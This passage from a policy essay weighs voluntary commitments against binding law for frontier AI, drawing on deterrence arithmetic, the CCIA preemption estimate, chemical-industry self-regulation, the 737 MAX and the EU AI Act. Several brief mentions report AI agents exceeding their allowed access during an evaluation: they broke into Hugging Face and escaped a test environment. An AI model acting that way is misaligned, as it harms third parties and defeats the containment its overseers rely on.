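Weak tests are a problem for Strait too, since a regulator with the power to block a release would have to use them. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. It flags 8 dangerous models and 18 safe ones, so a regulator that blocked every flagged model would be wrong in 18 of 26 cases. But only 2 of the 74 models that passed would be dangerous, so the share of dangerous models among those released would fall from 10% to under 3%. Whether blocking the flagged models is worthwhile depends on how much harm a dangerous release would do compared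 with a mistaken delay.

### Expertise and access

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that "laws alone will not make advanced AI safe" and argues that some of the work has to start inside the companies. He proposes that developers write shared standards for monitoring their models now, with or without the government. The argument has force because developers know how their models behave in training, which officials mostly can't observe, and they can revise a standard in weeks. Lehane offers these standards as a supplement to legislation, which he also wants.

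Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them help write the rules, but a poor reason to let them decide whether they have complied. OpenAI's responders had plenty of expertise in June 2026, when they linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation and advised that nobody had to stop it. Governments can also hire experts, as AISI has.

A related argument is that companies open up more readily to people who can't punish them. An engineer may well show a visiting scientist a flaw that a company lawyer would hide from an inspector. Anthropic gave METR desks although no law required it to. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, attribute a general version of this idea to Jennifer Nash and John Ehrenfeld, who argued in 1997 that an industry can control its members without penalties, through embarrassment, shared norms and the spread of good practice.

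Voluntary access can also arrive late or stop. By April 2024, three of four developers had reportedly not given AISI the early access they had agreed to. And a law can protect candid reporting. American pilots must be licensed, but they can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. A frontier AI law could similarly protect companies that report near misses, while punishing those that conceal actual harm.

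### What the $600 billion estimate assumes

The best-known figure for the cost of AI rules comes from CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Wagener argues that conflicting laws slow the spread of AI because sellers must build different versions for different states and insure against more lawsuits.

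The first $39 billion comes from cheaper contracts. Wagener assumes that the government will spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade, that AI makes workers 15% more productive, and that one national rule would raise AI use by 20%. That gives a saving of $0.15 \times 0.20 = 3\%$, all of which he assumes contractors would pass on to the government in lower prices.

The other $561 billion is extra tax. Wagener takes an estimate from Penn Wharton, a budget research group, that AI will make the economy 1.5% larger by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. He multiplies each year's gain by 17.3%, the usual federal share of the economy, and adds up the results. But Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, and Wagener credits all of it to preemption in his table. His calculation works only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained, but he writes elsewhere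 that adoption would only slow. If preemption raised the gain by 20%, the figure he uses for contracts, the extra tax would be about $112 billion.

Six months earlier, his CCIA paper *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the total benefit at up to $269 billion. That figure assumed that AI made workers 25% more productive and used a different growth forecast. He later lowered the estimated saving on contracts from $65 billion to $39 billion and raised the estimated tax gain from $204 billion to $561 billion. The total more than doubled in half a year, mostly because of the new forecast, so the estimate is not much use for setting policy.

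Wagener's argument also doesn't measure the cost of safety testing. The 131 state AI laws he counts as enacted in 2025 cover every kind of subject, and the frontier laws apply to only a few very large companies. A federal law that required testing and replaced the state laws would fully answer his argument. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asks for something close to this, a temporary override of certain state laws while Congress develops a lasting framework. Utah's Doug Fiefia objects that even a three-year override is "a lifetime in AI".

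*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, replies that the costs of regulation are trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That is probably true of publishing a framework, but real containment is more expensive. OpenAI said that its new security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

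### Arguments for a legal duty

Britain's business committee wants independent evaluators to have access by law. It reasons that when participation is voluntary, a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse. Refusals may now be rare, since nearly all the leading American developers have testing agreements with their government, although Meta was missing from the May 2026 list. Even a company that has signed can still hand over its model two days before launch.

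Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause, and the same argument applies to slow tests. If a six-week trial with amateurs delays a launch and customers can't tell a thorough trial from a quick one, a company that skips the trial gets six more weeks of sales. But OpenAI gave up the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra without being ordered to, so companies do sometimes accept such losses. Nobody knows how long they would keep doing so while falling behind competitors.

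The company being tested also sets the pass mark. Lehane makes this complaint about his own industry, writing that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and calling the result "private governance". A company's rules may be stricter than any that Congress would pass, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though it had respectable grounds for a lower rating. But a company can relax its own rules before the next launch.

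The last argument is that weak evidence can be worse than none. King and Lenox describe how a shared industry standard can be a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike. It can also serve as insurance, because a firm that has an accident can say it followed accepted practice. Something like this may happen with system cards. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for one risk, but most buyers would have seen only the rating. If a hospital cancels its own checks because a card is labelled "independently tested", it is less safe than it would be without the card. But a hospital that reads the card carefully benefits from it, so this argument supports regulating what companies claim more than it supports stopping voluntary tests.

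### When skipping a test pays

A simple model of deterrence shows how reputation and law fit together. Let $g$ be what a firm gains by skipping a test and $p$ the chance that someone finds out. If they do, the firm loses $L$ in reputation and pays a fine of $F$. A firm that cares only about money complies when

$$p(L+F) > g$$

In this invented example, skipping the test gains the firm $50 million, and getting caught costs it $100 million in lost business.

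| Situation | $p$ | $F$ | Expected loss, $p(100+F)$ | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, little scrutiny | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | Skips |
| A fine the size of California's maximum | 0.2 | 1 | 20.2 | Skips |
| A large fine | 0.2 | 200 | 60 | Complies |
| No fine, close scrutiny | 0.6 | 0 | 60 | Complies |

At a 20% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $50/0.2 - 100 = 150$. With no fine, the chance of detection has to exceed $50/100 = 50\%$. So a voluntary system can work if enough outsiders are watching and customers react to what they find. Evaluators working inside a company, whistleblowers and audits all raise the chance of detection, while a $1 million fine on its own has almost no effect.

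The result in the fourth row depends on the firm having a reputation to lose. If a little-known developer would lose only 10 when caught, a 60% chance of detection gives it an expected loss of 6, and it skips the test. If beating a rival to market raises the gain from skipping to 150, neither the fine of 200 nor the closer scrutiny is enough to make the firm test. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 650.

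A regulator may also catch a firm but fail to fine it. If the regulator wins only half its cases, the third row becomes $0.2 \times (100 + 0.5 \times 200) = 40$, and the firm skips the test. Vague promises and statutes lower the regulator's chances of winning. The law should punish firms for skipping or hiding a test, but not for finding a danger, because otherwise the cheapest way to avoid a fine is not to test.

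The model leaves out conscience, which some people at these companies clearly have. It also leaves out honest mistakes. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the threat of a fine could not have made it stop them that week, but that threat might have led the company to pay for better monitoring beforehand.

### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

A company that already tests its models has a reason to want testing required of rivals that don't. In the September essay, Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He asked for common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development. He also endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature, including SB 813 and AB 1405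 on outside assessors and auditors, and said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them after the recent jump in capabilities.

In 2025, OpenAI had warned Governor Gavin Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". Lehane now lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI has supported, but Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against the bill before it passed. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models during training and testing. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, when a reputation for responsibility is financially valuable.

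Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra rules could form a "moat" around established developers. Newer companies would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and committees that OpenAI already has. OpenAI made the same point in its 2025 letter, which argued for fewer state requirements. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% from one that earns $20 billion.

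Lehane answers that the rules should cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not startups or open models that compete on price. This exemption would protect a three-person company, but not one trying to become the seventh large developer. Kimura himself thinks the rules may both shield large developers from competition and provide necessary protection.

OpenAI's motive matters less than the text of the law. A buyer or legislator can check whether OpenAI is proposing any rule that would hurt it. Its proposed duty to notify the victims of an unauthorized break-in would have applied to its own conduct in July. Its June plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), would constrain the company less. CAISI (CAISSI's name at the time) would evaluate the most capable models, but Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance site, reports that the center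 could only recommend fixes, not block a release. Testing would then be mandatory, but the company would still decide whether to release the model, as it did with Astra.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry faced a similar choice after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association created a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress each year. When King and Lenox studied the program, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

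King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required the plants to report their toxic emissions, which King and Lenox weighted by how poisonous each chemical was. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and counted a plant as dirty if it emitted more than predicted. This kept large firms from looking bad merely because they were large.

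Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the program. In the main analysis, members also cleaned up more slowly than other firms. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but this comparison had little data because it relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that the program did not help members cut emissions faster, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so firms can improve a great deal for reasons other than the program.

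Reducing pollution was only one of the program's aims. Later research attributes fewer accidents at chemical plants to membership, although the estimated effect varies a lot with the method. AI developers' promises might likewise reduce some risks more than others.

The association later made outside certification mandatory, and auditors began work in 2005. In a preliminary draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' plants with others from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant drop in emissions due to certification. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for managing pollution, but the program set no limit on emissions. An annual audit of whether an AI developer follows its own framework could fail in the same way. However, Vidovic and colleagues also cite two careful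 studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut pollution more than uncertified ones.

The nuclear industry is a more encouraging example. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who found that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But the institute could turn to a federal regulator. It passed its own findings to the regulator twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs rely on outside pressure, including the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks.

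Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. But the nuclear power companies barely competed, while AI developers are racing each other. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's promises because a law made every large plant report its emissions in pounds. The comparison with AI fails because a model's danger has no such unit, and no law requires developers to report comparable figures.

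### Health pledges and salt targets in England

In 2011 the British government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which food companies, brewers, employers and others pledged to improve the nation's health. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said that partnership could bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Six health organizations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, they objected to conflicts of interest, weak measures and unclear consequences for companies that broke their pledges.

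Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018), in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, brought together an evaluation that ran from 2012 to 2015. The researchers read the signatories' plans and progress reports, interviewed people involved, and reviewed the evidence on whether each kind of pledge works. They then judged how many of the promised actions the deal had probably caused:

| Area | Share of actions the deal probably brought about |
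|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

Most of the other actions seemed to be under way already. One participant admitted that its pledges "were ones we were already delivering". Companies also preferred to give out information, which seldom changes what people eat or drink, and avoided stronger measures such as limits on marketing. Industry held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the deal.

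The percentages are judgments based on documents and interviews, because the researchers had no baseline or comparison group. But the researchers asked the right question for AI, which is whether developers would have done the same work without promising anything. Wang and colleagues could not answer it, though they could show which developers had published evidence of keeping their White House promises.

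Salt allows a better comparison, because England tried two voluntary schemes, one after the other. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency set a goal of cutting average salt consumption from 9.5 grams a day to 6. It published targets for 85 types of food, tracked the salt in products and tested people's urine to see how much salt they ate. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that salt fell by 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011.

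The Responsibility Deal then gave food companies more freedom to set and monitor the targets themselves. In *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake*, Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues (2019) used the urine tests to compare the trend before and after the change. Men's salt intake had been falling by about 0.2 grams a day each year, and after 2011 it fell roughly half as fast. The deal may not explain the whole slowdown. According to a comment published by the Science Media Centre, many people dislike unsalted food, so later cuts may have been harder than early ones.

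Neither scheme forced a company to remove any salt. In the first, a public body set the targets and checked them, which suggests that AISI or its American counterpart could achieve something by publishing common tests and each developer's results, even before Parliament or Congress acts. The analogy is weaker for rare disasters. A laboratory can measure salt in urine every few years, but it may not be clear that a test failed to predict an AI catastrophe until the catastrophe happens.

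### Aircraft makers that certify their own designs

A binding law can still leave companies to test their own products. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of its work on new aircraft to the manufacturer's employees. They know the design, and the agency could not afford to replace them. Boeing engineers checked parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and two of its pilots gave misleading information about the change to the FAA staff who decided on pilot training. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report criticized the conflict of interest in the delegation system. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this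 delegated work perceived undue pressure.

The FRONTIER Act's annual auditors could face a milder version of the same pressure from the developers that choose them. A law that relies on such auditors needs officials with enough expertise to notice a bad audit.

Aviation law still had consequences that a voluntary scheme lacks. The FAA grounded the plane for 20 months, and Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation, to settle a criminal charge that it had defrauded the agency. Congress also tightened the rules on delegation. Flying remained extremely safe by historical standards, so delegation may be a reasonable system with serious faults. But a similar law may not work as well for AI, because aircraft engineers have had a century to learn why planes crash and can write requirements for a wing that they could not write for a model's honesty.

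### How far European law already binds the same companies

The European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, including American companies that sell in Europe. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before the duties took effect into compliance.

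The act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by red-teaming), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

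The company in the earlier example has $600 million in revenue and a model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If it sells that model in France, it could be fined about $18 million for breaking the European rules, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. In the invented deterrence example, a fine that large would make a firm comply even if the chance of detection were about 7%.

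The EU's AI Act does not set a pass mark either. Under a code of practice published in July 2025 to explain how developers can comply, they write their own safety frameworks and decide which risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though the act still binds it. The important difference from the Seoul commitments is that the European Commission can reject a company's reasoning and penalize the company.

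The act's reach is less certain before a model is launched. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but some of its duties for general-purpose models are meant to apply throughout a model's life. A developer whose unreleased agents escaped from a test could therefore dispute whether the act covered them. A developer could also choose to sell a model only outside Europe.

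The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* said that OpenAI's requests were close to a system the EU had just agreed to scale back. The cuts mainly affected a different part of the EU's AI Act from the one OpenAI's requests resembled. A July 2026 law postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but the European Commission still gained its powers over general-purpose models in August 2026.

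Four months is too short to judge how well the Commission will use those powers, and one weak or badly chosen case could set its work back for years. But the act weakens one argument against American and British legislation, which is the cost to developers. Several of the largest already have to evaluate their models and document the results for a regulator, so a similar American or British duty would cost them less than an entirely new one. It would also let outsiders read the full safety reports. European law mostly doesn't allow this, because developers send those reports to the Commission in confidence. If the Commission makes a company fix its model, hospitals in Ohio and Leeds will probably get the improved version, but they won't be able to read the report that led to it.
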